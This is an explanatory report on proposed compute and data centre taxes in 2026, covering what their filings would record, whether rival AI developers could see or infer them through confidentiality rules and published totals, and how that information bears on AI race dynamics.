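# What compute tax filings reveal to rival AI developers, and whether that makes a race safer

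## What is a compute tax, and why might its filings matter in an AI race?

A compute tax is a levy on the computing power behind artificial intelligence. It may apply to the hardware itself, the use of that hardware, or the receipts of the data centres that supply it. In each case, someone has to file a return stating how much there is to tax, and that return would contain information about one of the main inputs to the most capable AI systems. The companies that build those systems are racing each other, and much of the theory about such races depends on what each competitor knows about the others. A tax meant mainly to raise money could therefore also tell competitors something about one another, though it is unclear whether that would make the race safer.

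### Compute, and why developers need so much of it

"Compute" means computing power. It can be measured in chips, chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or single arithmetic operations, known as FLOP. The companies that matter most here are the developers, meaning those that train the most capable AI models. A developer's rivals are the other developers.

Training uses so much compute because of the way it works. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is at bottom a huge collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the model, compares the model's guess at the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the token that really came next, and shifts the parameters slightly so that a better guess becomes likelier. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. By a common rule of thumb, the whole process takes about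 six FLOP per parameter per token. Take an invented model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

A chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 42 million hours to do this, so 20,000 of them would take nearly three months.

AI developers use compute for large training runs, for experiments, many of which fail, and for every answer they serve to a customer. They keep buying more compute because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. This spending is now large enough to attract the attention of tax policymakers. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, a white paper of August 2026, puts this year's data centre spending by the hyperscalers (the handful of companies with the largest data centres) at roughly $700 billion.

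### Taxing the stock and taxing the flow

*Public Finance in the Age of AI*, by the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), distinguishes taxes on stocks from taxes on flows. The stock is the capital equipment, such as chips, servers and the buildings that house them. The flow is the services that the equipment provides, which a government might measure in tokens generated. Korinek and Lockwood call a tax on the stock a "compute tax" and a tax on the flow a "token tax". In public debate, "compute tax" covers both, as well as taxes on data centre receipts. The wider sense is more useful here because all of these taxes would generate filings.

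The distinction matters to economists because the two taxes discourage different things. Investors fund a data centre only if they expect at least the ordinary return for its level of risk, so taxing that return prevents some data centres from being built. A tax on AI services that people buy for their own use works like a sales tax and largely leaves the decision to build unchanged. Korinek and Lockwood therefore favour consumption taxes while human labour is becoming less important to the economy but people still do most of the consuming. In that period they would accept a token tax if it exempted business use. They reserve compute taxes mainly for a later, more speculative economy in which autonomous AI systems use much of what they produce, which a tax on human consumption would not cover. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate on the capital of such systems equals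 the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4 percent.

The choice of tax base affects what a filing would reveal. A return for a stock tax would show what a company held on some date, whereas a return for a flow tax would show what it did over some period. A token tax on final consumers, which Korinek and Lockwood prefer for the nearer future, would probably reveal the least about a race. Training a model involves no sale to a consumer, so the training run, which a rival would most like to know about, would never appear on the return.

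### Who wants one, and who does not

Most supporters are concerned first with jobs and revenue. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the US government will collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes in 2026, against $404 billion in corporate taxes. If AI takes over work that people now do for wages, payroll tax revenue will shrink just as more people need help. Dario Amodei, who heads the developer Anthropic, and Tom Steyer, then a candidate for governor of California, both proposed a token tax for this sort of reason. Steyer's version would charge a fraction of a cent per unit of data and pay the proceeds into a public wealth fund. Other supporters, according to Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, would use the money for a universal basic income.

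Local harms are another motive. Jacobs reports in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants an excise tax (a tax on a particular good or activity) on the energy that data centres use, partly because household electricity bills are rising. The Senate white paper also cites strained water supplies, noise and lost farmland.

Other supporters want the tax to slow AI down. The economist Simon Johnson has called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation", a remark that Economic Forces' newsletter essay *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) quotes in order to dispute it. The usual argument is that slower AI would give workers and policymakers time to adjust. Protection against an AI disaster is a rarer motive. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, list global security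 among the worries that lawmakers hope to address through taxes. Korinek and Lockwood mention existential risk in a footnote, as a reason for taxation that they leave aside. The Senate white paper does not give it as a reason, and its staff write that their tax "will not end data center development". Nobody seems to have considered what developers would learn from the filings when designing one of these taxes.

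Critics mainly object that compute is an input to many other activities, from drug discovery to fraud detection, so taxing it raises costs at every later stage of production and shrinks the economy before the government has any revenue to share out. They argue for taxing final consumption instead of production.

That is a strong argument against using a compute tax to raise money. It is weaker against someone who thinks that AI development endangers outsiders, because standard tax theory, which Korinek and Lockwood summarise, favours taxing activities that harm third parties. Economic Forces accepts that the tax would slow automation but doubts that slower is better, and suggests that compute may benefit outsiders enough to deserve a subsidy.

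Critics also have practical objections. Economic Forces reports Korinek's own view that a compute tax would raise only a little money. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, predicts that investment would move abroad while AI advanced at much the same pace. If so, filings under a national tax would be incomplete, because a developer could train its largest models in countries where it didn't have to file. Taxable compute is also hard to define. Training a language model surely counts, but the same chip might also render a video game. A vague definition would make tax returns less precise and therefore harder to learn from.

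### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

In May 2026 Bloomberg Government reported that nobody had formally introduced AI tax legislation in Congress. In a white paper that August, the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff proposed a tax on the gross receipts of data centre operators and promised draft legislation for the autumn.

On 23 October Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released the draft text of a data centre tax package with a technical description, according to the committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The package would create the excise tax and withdraw several existing tax breaks from data centres. It is less clear how much political support the draft has. *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin, says Wyden released it jointly with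 Senators Schumer, Bennet and Warren, but the committee's announcement names those three only as co-sponsors of a separate bill for displaced workers.

The draft leaves the tax rate blank, but the white paper mentioned a low single-digit percentage. Even a low rate can take a large share of profit, because a gross receipts tax allows no deduction for costs. A data centre that makes $10 of profit on every $100 of receipts would owe $3 under a 3 percent tax, or 30 percent of its profit. The Tax Foundation adds that such taxes accumulate along a supply chain, because each company pays on its full sales.

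Other proposals would measure quite different things. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), a survey by another law firm, describes a white paper by Senator Ruben Gallego that proposes a 10 percent tax on data centre revenue, and a bill by Senator Bernie Moreno that would tax away any state or city incentives given to a data centre. The *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (2026), a House bill from the office of Rep. Salinas, would tax data centres' electricity use.

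Some states are also moving to tax data centres. In June, Virginia's legislature sent its governor a budget that includes what Koklanaris (2026), in *Virginia Budget Keeps Data Center Break But Adds Energy Tax*, calls the nation's first electricity tax on data centres. In Wyoming, a legislative committee voted 13 to 1 on 30 November for a bill that would tax data centres at the same property rate as factories, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Legislators Advance Bill To Tax Big Data Centers Like Factories* (2026). The bill's size test is based on acreage rather than the number of chips.

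The November elections helped the sponsors in Congress. Voters favoured limits on data centres in 52 of the 53 local ballot measures decided by the middle of the month, according to a count Akin cites, and Wyden is due to chair the Finance Committee in 2027. Even so, Mayer Brown thinks a stand-alone data centre tax is unlikely to pass, and expects any success to come as part of a larger bill that Congress has to enact, such as the one that renews highway spending. Akin's lawyers suspect that withdrawing tax breaks would pass more easily than the new excise tax. That matters for disclosure because a company that loses a deduction just stops claiming it and would probably report little new, while a new tax on receipts needs a new return.

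No general compute tax is known to be in force anywhere as of the end of November 2026. Any statement about what the filings for such a tax would contain is therefore an inference from the proposals above and from comparable existing taxes.

### What the filings have to do with a race

A race model is a game theory model of competitors who can go faster by being less careful. In the AI case, two developers are working towards a system so powerful that whoever finishes first will shape what follows. Each must decide how long to spend testing its system and fixing the problems it finds, which slows it down. If the winner does too little of this, the system may fail in a way that harms everyone, including the loser. Each developer therefore gets the whole benefit of its own haste but bears only part of the danger, so both may take more risk than either would like. The model assumes that safety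 trades off against speed. Some real safety work surely helps development, but the assumption captures what worries people about an AI race.

What competitors know about each other matters a lot in such a race, and better information can make the race safer or more dangerous. If a developer knows it is six months ahead, it can spend five months on tests and still win. If it wrongly believes its rival is only a week behind, it may release the system untested. But a developer that thought it was level and learns it is six months behind may conclude that dropping its tests is the only way left to win. And if two developers discover that they are exactly level, both may be afraid to slow down. Formal versions of the model, covered in a later section, give different results on which effect is stronger.

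Compute tax filings are relevant to an AI race because compute is one of the few inputs to AI progress that outsiders can count. A tax would also affect the race by making compute more expensive, but this report focuses on what competitors could learn from the filings.

Whether rivals would learn anything that matters from the filings depends on three further questions. The first is whether they could see the filings at all. Tax authorities in most countries are legally required to keep returns secret, so rivals presumably could not, although the information could still get out without being published. The second is whether the filings would contain anything new. Developers and their suppliers already reveal a fair amount about their hardware, both in what they tell investors and through the visible construction of large buildings, and a return that only confirmed what everyone had worked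 out would not change anyone's behaviour. Even an accurate measure of compute might reveal little about how good the resulting models are. The third question, which the race models address, is whether a developer that did learn something new would become more careful or less.

If rivals cannot see the filings or already know what is in them, they learn little or nothing new, and there is little effect to study with the race models. If rivals do learn from the filings, a tax meant to pay for unemployment benefits could make an AI disaster more or less likely, depending on how they react.

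## What would developers have to report?

Under several of the proposed taxes, developers would report nothing themselves because another company would file the return. Tax law separates the taxpayer, who owes the money, from the remitter, who files and pays. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) notes that these can be different parties, as when a seller collects a consumption tax from its customers. If a developer rents chips from a cloud company (a firm that sells access to its computers over a network), the cloud company could therefore report the developer's compute on its own return. Some cloud companies also train models, so the company filing the return may be the developer's rival.

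No general compute tax is in force, so there is no standard form to consult. But a return, or the records behind it, would have to contain at least the figures needed to calculate the tax, which depend on the tax base.

### What each tax base requires

A tax on chips owned is the simplest. The owner would probably file once a year, as with many property taxes, and list how many chips it held on a given date, along with their type or value. The return would not show what the owner did with the chips, or whether it used them at all. It would also omit any chips the developer rented, which would appear on their owner's return. The Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff describe a hyperscaler that owns no part of a data centre but contracts, before it is built, to use all of its servers for many years.

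A tax on chip-hours applies to the use of chips instead of their ownership. Faivre and Cen consider a tax on purchases of data centre compute, which would cover both training and serving and which the operator could collect from its customers. Large developers could escape it by building their own data centres, unless the tax also covered internal use. It would then have to be a fixed charge per unit of compute, because there is no sale price to tax by percentage when a company uses its own chips.

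*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that cloud companies already log which hardware each customer rents and for how many hours, because they bill on that basis. A monthly or quarterly tax return would need little more than the totals from these logs.

Those billing totals do not separate training from serving customers, but Heim and colleagues think that cloud companies could often use other data they hold to distinguish the two. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, and the chips exchange far more data with each other than with the internet. In tests on a collection of more than 3,000 workloads, software distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. However, the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, in more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data centre. A customer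 could also disguise a training run, though this would probably slow it down, and would have a reason to do so if the law taxed training more heavily than serving customers.

To tax FLOP per training run, a tax authority would need the total number of operations in each run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. The car's speed would be the chips' FLOP per second. Developers can estimate the total before training, and others can verify it afterwards. The developer would probably have to file, because a cloud company does not normally look at its customers' code and may not know where one run ends and the next begins. A precedent outside tax law is the 2023 American executive order that set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for a single model, which President Trump revoked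 in January 2025. Faivre and Cen warn that developers would restructure their work to stay below any such threshold.

The most detailed design for a tax on tokens sold comes from Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*. The cloud company that runs a model would count the tokens billed to users and report the tax due. Rates would vary by model family and language, and the money would go to the user's country. A return would therefore have to break sales down by model and country. If the cloud company could not verify the count, it would charge an average amount for that type of model, and as a last resort outside auditors would examine how the model generates text. The tax would exempt business use. Tom Steyer's version would instead tax large-scale corporate use and exempt consumers, according to a campaign statement to Bloomberg Tax quoted by Bloomberg Government. Neither tax would cover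 training. Token counts would also be hard to compare between developers, because each developer's software splits text into tokens differently.

A tax on data centre receipts could require the least detailed return of any tax design. Wyoming's revenue director, Bret Fanning, told legislators that the state's sales tax returns contain only the amount of sales and the tax collected, with "really no purchase information", according to Wyoming Public Media's *Lawmakers consider higher taxes for data centers* (2026). A federal return modelled on Wyoming's could combine sales from dozens of sites and thousands of customers into one dollar figure.

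Electricity use is a rougher measure of compute, but it is metered. The Salinas bill would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at data centres with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. A site that owed $8.76 million for a year would have used 876 million kilowatt-hours, an average of 100 megawatts. If each chip, with its share of the cooling, drew 1.5 kilowatts, that would be enough to run about 67,000 chips. The meter would also count electricity used for ordinary web hosting, so the estimate only works for a site that does little besides AI.

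Bills that remove a tax break can require reporting, as can bills that create a new tax. Senator Mark Warner's bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, would deny AI data centres an accelerated write-off for new equipment and make operators report their electricity and water use. According to the Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden's Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy*, the Wyden draft would withdraw favourable treatment from some property trusts that buy data centres with at least 25 megawatts of peak demand. Those trusts would have to document the peak demand of each site they bought.

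The table compares the tax bases. Its entries are inferences from the proposals, and the filing intervals are guesses based on how similar taxes usually work.

| Tax base | Who would probably file | Figures needed | Likely interval | Separates training from serving customers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Owner: developer or cloud company | Number of chips, with type or value, on a set date | Yearly | No |
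| Chip-hours used | Cloud company or data centre operator | Hours, by type of chip if rates differ | Monthly or quarterly | No, unless the law taxes them differently |
| FLOP per training run | Developer | Total operations for each run | Per run, or a yearly list | Covers training only |
| Tokens sold | Cloud company or developer | Billed tokens by model, language and country | Monthly or quarterly | Covers service only |
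| Data centre receipts | Data centre operator | Receipts, plus costs under the Senate staff's design | Quarterly, with a yearly calculation | No |
| Electricity | Data centre operator | Kilowatt-hours by site | Monthly or quarterly | No |

### The Senate staff's design

The Senate staff's white paper uses receipts as the starting point for the tax, but its rules would require taxpayers to report much more than total receipts. The taxpayer would be the data centre's operator, broadly the party that runs and maintains it and can sell its services. Receipts are an adequate measure when the operator and customer are unrelated, but not when a company uses a data centre for its own AI models, because no sale takes place and there may be no receipts to tax.

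The staff's remedy is a floor they call "deemed minimum gross receipts". For each site, the operator would take a portion of the cost of its buildings and equipment, add the year's expenses such as rent, wages and electricity, and then add a profit markup typical of the technology industry. It would pay tax on this sum or its actual receipts, whichever was larger.

The white paper gives no worked example, so the following numbers are invented. A developer's own site cost $10 billion, of which the rules count one fifth each year. Rent, wages and electricity come to $500 million, and the markup is 20 percent:

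($2.0 billion + $0.5 billion) × 1.2 = $3.0 billion

At a 3 percent rate, the developer would owe $90 million. Someone who knew only that figure could work back to the $3 billion, but couldn't tell how much of it came from chips rather than concrete. The calculations behind the bill would be far more useful. If they listed $6 billion of the site's cost under AI servers, someone who assumed $50,000 per chip could estimate that the site held about 120,000 chips.

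The floor would apply to two kinds of company, and the white paper gives an example threshold for each. A "massive data center operator" might be any business whose data centre assets have an unadjusted basis (roughly what it paid for them, before depreciation) above $25 billion. The floor would apply to every site it owned, leased or ran. A "major data center payor" might be any taxpayer spending at least $2 billion a year on data centre services. The floor would apply to any site where the payor used more than half of the services, whatever the operator's size.

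This test of majority use matters most for developers that rent. To apply it, an operator would have to work out how much of each site a large customer used. It would also need to know whether the customer spent $2 billion a year across all its suppliers. The operator's own books wouldn't show this, so presumably the customer would have to certify it. The staff do not explain how to measure half of a site's services. A developer with a negotiated discount might use 60 percent of a site's chip-hours but account for only 45 percent of its receipts, so the result would depend on which measure was used.

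Whichever measure the law adopted, operators would have records of a large customer's share of each site. The return might need only a ticked box to confirm majority use, with the percentage kept back for an auditor to check.

The largest operators would not need the test, because all their sites would be subject to the floor anyway. But the Wyden draft sets a higher tax rate for data centres that hyperscalers use, according to Mayer Brown, so an operator would need to know its customers to apply the right rate. Very small operators would also need to know their customers, because the white paper exempts them only if they do not sell to a hyperscaler. The staff also want the floor to apply where a large company controls a site by financing or guaranteeing it, so operators might have to disclose those contracts too.

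The tax would also exempt the share of a site's assets that predates 2024, except for the largest companies. In the staff's example, a site with $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would get a 20 percent reduction. To claim it, the operator would have to split its equipment costs into pre-2024 and later, so a series of returns would show how quickly each site was growing. Because the largest companies would not qualify, this history would be missing for the sites that would interest rivals most.

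As designed, the tax treats a dollar of receipts the same whether the chips were used for training or for serving customers. The staff also leave open how to treat data centres abroad that serve the American market.

### From a tax payment to chips and FLOP

A charge per chip-hour would be much easier to convert into compute than a tax on receipts. Suppose the rate is $0.10 per chip-hour and a developer's bill for one quarter is $36 million. A quarter has about 2,190 hours, and one chip could plausibly perform 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second.

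$36 million ÷ $0.10 = 360 million chip-hours

360 million ÷ 2,190 hours ≈ 164,000 chips running without pause

360 million × 3,600 seconds × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 5 × 10^26 FLOP

The first line is exact if every chip-hour carries the same charge. The second depends on how busy the chips were, because a developer with 328,000 chips that used each one half the time would owe the same tax. The third is the least reliable because it depends on the type of chip and how efficiently the developer used it. Heim and colleagues estimated that 10^26 FLOP would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then among the most advanced, about 90 days. At that rate, 360 million chip-hours would yield only about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer chips do more in an hour, so the third line could just as easily be too low.

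A percentage tax would add another unknown, the price the developer paid per chip-hour. If the $36 million were 3 percent of what the developer paid for compute, it would have spent $1.2 billion. That buys 600 million chip-hours at $2 each, or 300 million at $4. Large customers negotiate their prices privately, so an outsider would have to guess the price.

Even an exact figure for total FLOP would not show how the developer used the compute. It might have put all 5 × 10^26 FLOP into one training run, or trained eight models the size of the invented one in the previous section, which took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, with some left over. It might also have run hundreds of small experiments, or trained nothing and used the compute to answer customers' questions. Heim and colleagues treat a customer's total as an upper limit on the size of any single workload within it. In a tax return, that limit would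 hold only for one filer and one period. A run that began in March and finished in May would fall across two quarterly returns, and if a developer used several cloud suppliers, its compute would be split among those companies' filings.

### Scale and progress

Scale is how much compute a developer has or uses, and progress is what the compute produced. Chips, chip-hours, receipts and electricity all measure scale. Two developers could each report 360 million chip-hours even if one had finished its best model yet and the other had abandoned a failed run. Reported scale can even fall as a developer makes progress. Irwin and colleagues imagine a developer that improves its software until the model needs half as many FLOP to write the same 1,000 tokens. Under a FLOP tax, its bill for that work would halve, and a rival looking at the return might wrongly conclude that the developer was scaling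 back.

Some tax designs do reveal something about progress. Token sales reflect demand for models already on the market, so a jump after a release would suggest that the new model was a success, but they reveal nothing about the model still in training.

A levy on each training run would reveal more, because each filing would show that a developer had trained something. Sammet and Wale proposed such a levy at an AI governance hackathon to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI with human-like ability across most tasks). Their formula uses the number of parameters in the model, the amount and type of training data, and the amount of data used in any earlier training of the same model. In a simplified example, a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text would incur a levy of $1 billion, which they estimated at 200 times the cost of training it. To support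 the figures they report, developers would keep logs of what ran on their chips and a lab book describing each model's architecture.

A rival with that return would know roughly when the developer trained a model, how large it was and whether it was built on an earlier one. The rival could also estimate the compute used in training from the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, without knowing anything about the chips. But the rival would know only the outline of the training recipe, and not whether the model was any good.

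None of the bills now in Congress would tax training runs in this way. The proposed federal taxes rely mainly on receipts and electricity, so the returns most likely to exist in the next few years would measure scale.

Developers might report their progress most directly when claiming a tax break. Faivre and Cen raise the possibility of lower taxes for systems that score well on standard tests of safety, fairness or privacy. To claim the lower rate, a developer would have to submit test results for each system, which would describe how the system behaves regardless of how much compute went into it. Faivre and Cen consider the idea fragile because developers might train their systems to pass the tests without changing the underlying risk much.

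## Could rivals learn what is in the filings?

A rival could not simply ask to see a developer's return, because section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code makes U.S. federal tax returns confidential, for companies as well as people. If Congress added a compute tax to that code, returns for it would also be confidential unless the new law made an exception. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff mention neither secrecy nor publication in their white paper, so returns for their tax would presumably be confidential.

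That secrecy prevents the tax authority from disclosing the filings, but does much less to prevent competitors from working out the figures by other means. Legislatures have also sometimes lifted it.

### What section 6103 covers

Under the tax code, a return includes every schedule, attachment and list filed with it. The code also protects "return information", which includes a taxpayer's identity, receipts, assets and payments, whether the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is examining the return, and nearly anything else the IRS collects to decide what someone owes. A list of AI servers attached to an operator's return would be confidential, as would any usage logs the operator later gave an auditor. The IRS also could not confirm that a particular developer had filed.

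Deleting the company's name would not make the rest of a filing public, because return information stays confidential even when it identifies nobody. Chung (2025), in *Disclosure of Federal Tax Return Information to Congressional Committees*, cites a 1987 Supreme Court decision, *Church of Scientology v. IRS*, for this rule. A freedom of information request would also fail, because general access laws do not override section 6103, according to *Introduction to Disclosure* (2023), a chapter of the IRS staff manual.

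An official who wilfully discloses a return commits a felony punishable by up to five years in prison and a $5,000 fine. Looking at a return without authority is punishable by up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. Federal employees convicted of either offence also lose their jobs, and the taxpayer can sue the government for damages. A developer might pay far more than these fines for a rival's figures, so the deterrent is mainly prison.

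Section 6103, however, covers only filings under the federal tax code. The secrecy of filings for a state data centre tax would depend on that state's law, and Congress would have to separately protect any report sent to another agency. Section 6103 also binds only public officials and people who receive returns through one of its exceptions, so it doesn't stop a cloud company from using the records behind its own return.

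The exceptions allow disclosure for tax administration, criminal proceedings, government audits and child support enforcement, or with the taxpayer's consent. None of these is meant for competitors, but Congress can make a return public. The chair of either chamber's tax committee, or of their joint committee, can request any return in writing without a committee vote. The committee may then submit it to the full House or Senate in open session, which Chung says is in effect a power to publicise it.

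The House Ways and Means Committee used this power to obtain and release the tax returns of Donald Trump and related businesses. It requested them in 2019 and received them in 2022 after a court fight. A developer might be less able to delay a request, because a company could not raise the separation-of-powers questions that arose in Trump's case. But tax committees mostly ask for statistics. If one published a developer's return, it would probably be in a political dispute over that company, so rivals could hardly rely on such releases for regular information.

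Britain has a similar default. Its tax authority, HMRC, has a statutory duty of confidentiality that covers the digital services tax, a 2 percent tax on the UK revenues of large search engines, social media platforms and online marketplaces. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Digital Services Tax* (2022) therefore kept the payers anonymous, even though the office audits the government for Parliament. It could still report that Amazon, eBay, Google and Apple had publicly acknowledged paying the tax or expecting to, because the duty does not apply to the companies.

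### When legislatures lift the secrecy

Congress once used a single sentence to exempt information reported for a tax from section 6103. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform, charged health insurers an annual fee. *H. R. 4872*, which amended the act that same year, provides in a clause on insurers' reports that section 6103 "shall not apply to any information reported under this subsection".

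The fee's design suggests why. Congress fixed the industry's total in advance, at $8 billion for 2014 and rising to $14.3 billion for 2018, and divided it by market share. Every insurer with more than $25 million in net premiums had to report them to the IRS each year (Baxley, Keller and Robbins 2015). An insurer that wrote $30 billion in premiums and received a bill for $400 million in 2014 would have owed 5 percent of the $8 billion, so it could infer that the industry's premiums came to roughly $600 billion. It would have needed its competitors' figures to check that the IRS had added up the industry's premiums correctly.

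A compute tax with a fixed rate would not create this problem, because each operator could calculate its own bill. If Congress instead set a revenue target and divided it among developers by their share of compute, they would have a good argument for seeing each other's numbers. Health insurers also had less to lose from disclosure than AI developers would, because they already reported premiums in public filings to state regulators. Congress has since repealed the fee, but the clause shows that a short provision is enough to open a tax return to disclosure.

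Australia goes further and publishes the figures itself. Every year the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) lists large companies' total income, taxable income and tax payable, taken directly from their tax returns (ATO, *About the corporate tax transparency report 2023–24*). The list covers every corporate entity with total income of at least A$100 million. For the 2023–24 income year, it named 4,110 entities, which together paid A$95.7 billion in company tax (ATO, 2025).

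Ordinary secrecy still applies to everything outside these figures. The ATO's *Report of entity tax information* says the office cannot release anything beyond what it publishes there, and must leave out any changes it made to a company's tax bill after an audit. A rival would also have to wait for the figures. The ATO published the 2023–24 list in October 2025, about fifteen months after the income year ended, and a developer might have trained and replaced several models by then.

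Critics doubt that Australia's list reveals much about tax. TaxConnections' *Australian Tax Office to Publish Tax Data for Large Companies*, a blog post about the original law, objects that total income has little economic relevance because it is a gross figure. But for a rival interested in scale, a gross figure is more useful than profit. A similar list for a tax on data centre receipts would show each named company's entire tax base.

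Part of the Australian list already works much like this. The ATO's *Check your corporate tax transparency data* (2026) confirms that the list includes any entity, whatever its size, that reports owing petroleum resource rent tax, a special tax on oil and gas profits. The rate is 40 percent, so anyone who sees a payment of A$40 million can infer a taxable profit of A$100 million. But oil companies do not race each other to a single prize, and the Australian parliament did not have to consider what rivals might do with the numbers.

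American local governments also often disclose property valuations, partly so that owners can check whether the assessor has treated them like their neighbours. The equipment lists that businesses file with the assessor are more often confidential. Under a property tax bill like Wyoming's, rivals might therefore see a site's assessed value but not how much of it came from chips.

### What a published total gives away

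Even where every return stays secret, governments publish how much a tax raised. If only a few companies pay it, each can subtract its own payment from the total to work out what the others paid combined.

Suppose developers A, B and C pay $50 million, $30 million and $20 million in compute tax, and the treasury announces that the tax raised $100 million. B can subtract its own payment to find that A and C paid $70 million between them. The larger of those two payments must be at least half of that, so B knows it is between $35 million and $70 million. A and C can do the same calculation for their own rivals.

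| Developer | Own payment | Rivals' combined payment | What the larger rival must have paid | What it did pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 25 to 50 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 70 | 35 to 70 | 50 |
| C | 20 | 80 | 40 to 80 | 50 |

These ranges are wide, but a little outside knowledge narrows them. If B can tell from C's buildings and chip orders that C paid between 15 and 25, then A must have paid between 45 and 55. If C left the market, A and B would be the only payers, and each could work out the other's exact figure without any outside knowledge.

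A series of totals would also show B how fast its rivals were growing as a group. Suppose the tax raises 150 the next year, and B's own payment rises 20 percent, from 30 to 36. Its rivals' combined payment has then risen 63 percent, from 70 to 114. B can tell that it is falling behind in taxed compute, but not which rival is pulling ahead.

Statistical agencies face the same problem when they publish figures for an industry with few companies, and they have rules for withholding a total that would give too much away. The simplest sets a minimum number of contributors, often three. A dominance rule withholds the total if the largest one or two contributors account for too much of it, say 85 percent. A third method, the p-percent rule, protects the largest contributor from the second largest, which can make the closest estimate because it has the most to subtract. The agency withholds the total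 if

total − largest − second largest < p% of the largest

With payments of 50, 30 and 20, the left side is 20. If p is 10, the right side is 5, so the agency can publish the total. If the payments were 50, 46 and 4, the left side would be 4 and the agency would have to withhold the total. Otherwise, the company paying 46 could subtract its own payment from the total and learn that its larger rival had paid no more than 54, within 8 percent of the actual amount.

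Withholding one figure may not keep it secret. If a treasury reports total revenue and the revenue from every state but one, anyone can find the missing state's revenue by subtraction. The treasury then has to withhold a second state's figure or combine the two.

Section 6103 contains a looser version of these rules. In *Church of Scientology v. IRS*, the Supreme Court describes a proviso, the Haskell Amendment, that excludes data from "return information" if its form cannot identify a taxpayer directly or indirectly. Chung gives the sum of several taxpayers' incomes as an example of a statistic that officials may release. A total from two payers is harder to defend, since each could subtract its own figure to find the other's. But a government can't easily hide what a tax raised, because voters and legislators expect an account of the money. The practical remedy would be to report the revenue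 under a broader line such as "other excise taxes".

Britain's digital services tax has few payers. In its first year it raised £358 million from 18 business groups, and five of them paid £324 million of that, according to the National Audit Office. Those five paid an average of about £65 million each. The tax rate is 2 percent and the first £25 million of UK revenue is exempt, so this implies that each group had an average of around £3.3 billion in revenue of the kind the tax covers, ignoring reliefs.

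The auditors gave one combined figure for the top five, which protected them fairly well. If one of the five had paid £120 million, it would have known that the other four had paid £204 million together, but the largest of them could have paid anything from £51 million to £204 million. The UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025) gives only the yearly totals, which rose from £380 million in 2021–22 to £808 million in 2024–25. A large payer could still subtract its own payments from these totals and see whether the others' combined payments were growing faster than its own.

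How much an American compute tax would reveal depends on how finely the Treasury broke down the revenue it reported. Many companies would pay a tax on every data centre operator, most of them not AI developers, so rivals would learn little from a single national total. But if the Treasury separately reported what it raised under the Senate staff's minimum-receipts floor for the largest companies, a handful of them might account for nearly all of that revenue. Revenue figures by county would reveal even more, because the figure for a county with one large data centre would effectively be that site's tax bill.

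### Company accounts

Investors expect listed companies to publish their costs, including their tax bills. The ATO's *Public information* notes that before Australia published its list, the public learned about companies' tax affairs mainly from their statutory accounts.

If a tax has a single known rate, rivals can work out a company's tax base from the amount it paid. If a company disclosed that it had paid $240 million in data centre tax at 3 percent, its tax base was $8 billion. If the law had two rates, say 2 and 4 percent, the same payment could mean a tax base anywhere from $6 billion to $12 billion, depending on how the company's sites were split between the rates.

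But the company might never disclose the payment. The tax note in a company's accounts covers taxes on income, and a tax on gross receipts would normally be included in other operating costs. The company would have to show it separately only if it was large enough to matter to investors, and $240 million might not be large enough for a company with hundreds of billions in sales. A disclosed figure would also combine AI with everything else the company's data centres did. Developers with no listed shares or bonds generally don't have to publish accounts in the United States. Published accounts would therefore reveal most about the large cloud companies, whose spending rivals can already follow in their reports to investors.

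### The supplier as rival

When a cloud company files the return, it may handle the figures of a developer it competes with. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff note that an owner could lease compute to "a direct competitor".

A cloud company that also builds AI models would learn little more about a rival developer from the tax, because its billing records already show the developer's chip-hours. Contracts and internal barriers may keep that information from the staff who build models, and a tax return would not remove those protections. But more people at the company would see the figures, because its tax department would need them.

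A supplier would learn something new from the tax only if it had to ask about the developer's other suppliers. Under the Senate staff's design, stricter rules apply to some sites when the main customer spends at least $2 billion a year in total on data centre services. Suppose a developer pays one supplier $1.2 billion a year. If the developer certifies that it meets the threshold, the supplier can infer that it spends at least $800 million elsewhere. If it certifies that it is below the threshold, the supplier learns that it spends less than that. Section 6103 would not prevent the supplier from using this information, because it came from the developer, not the IRS.

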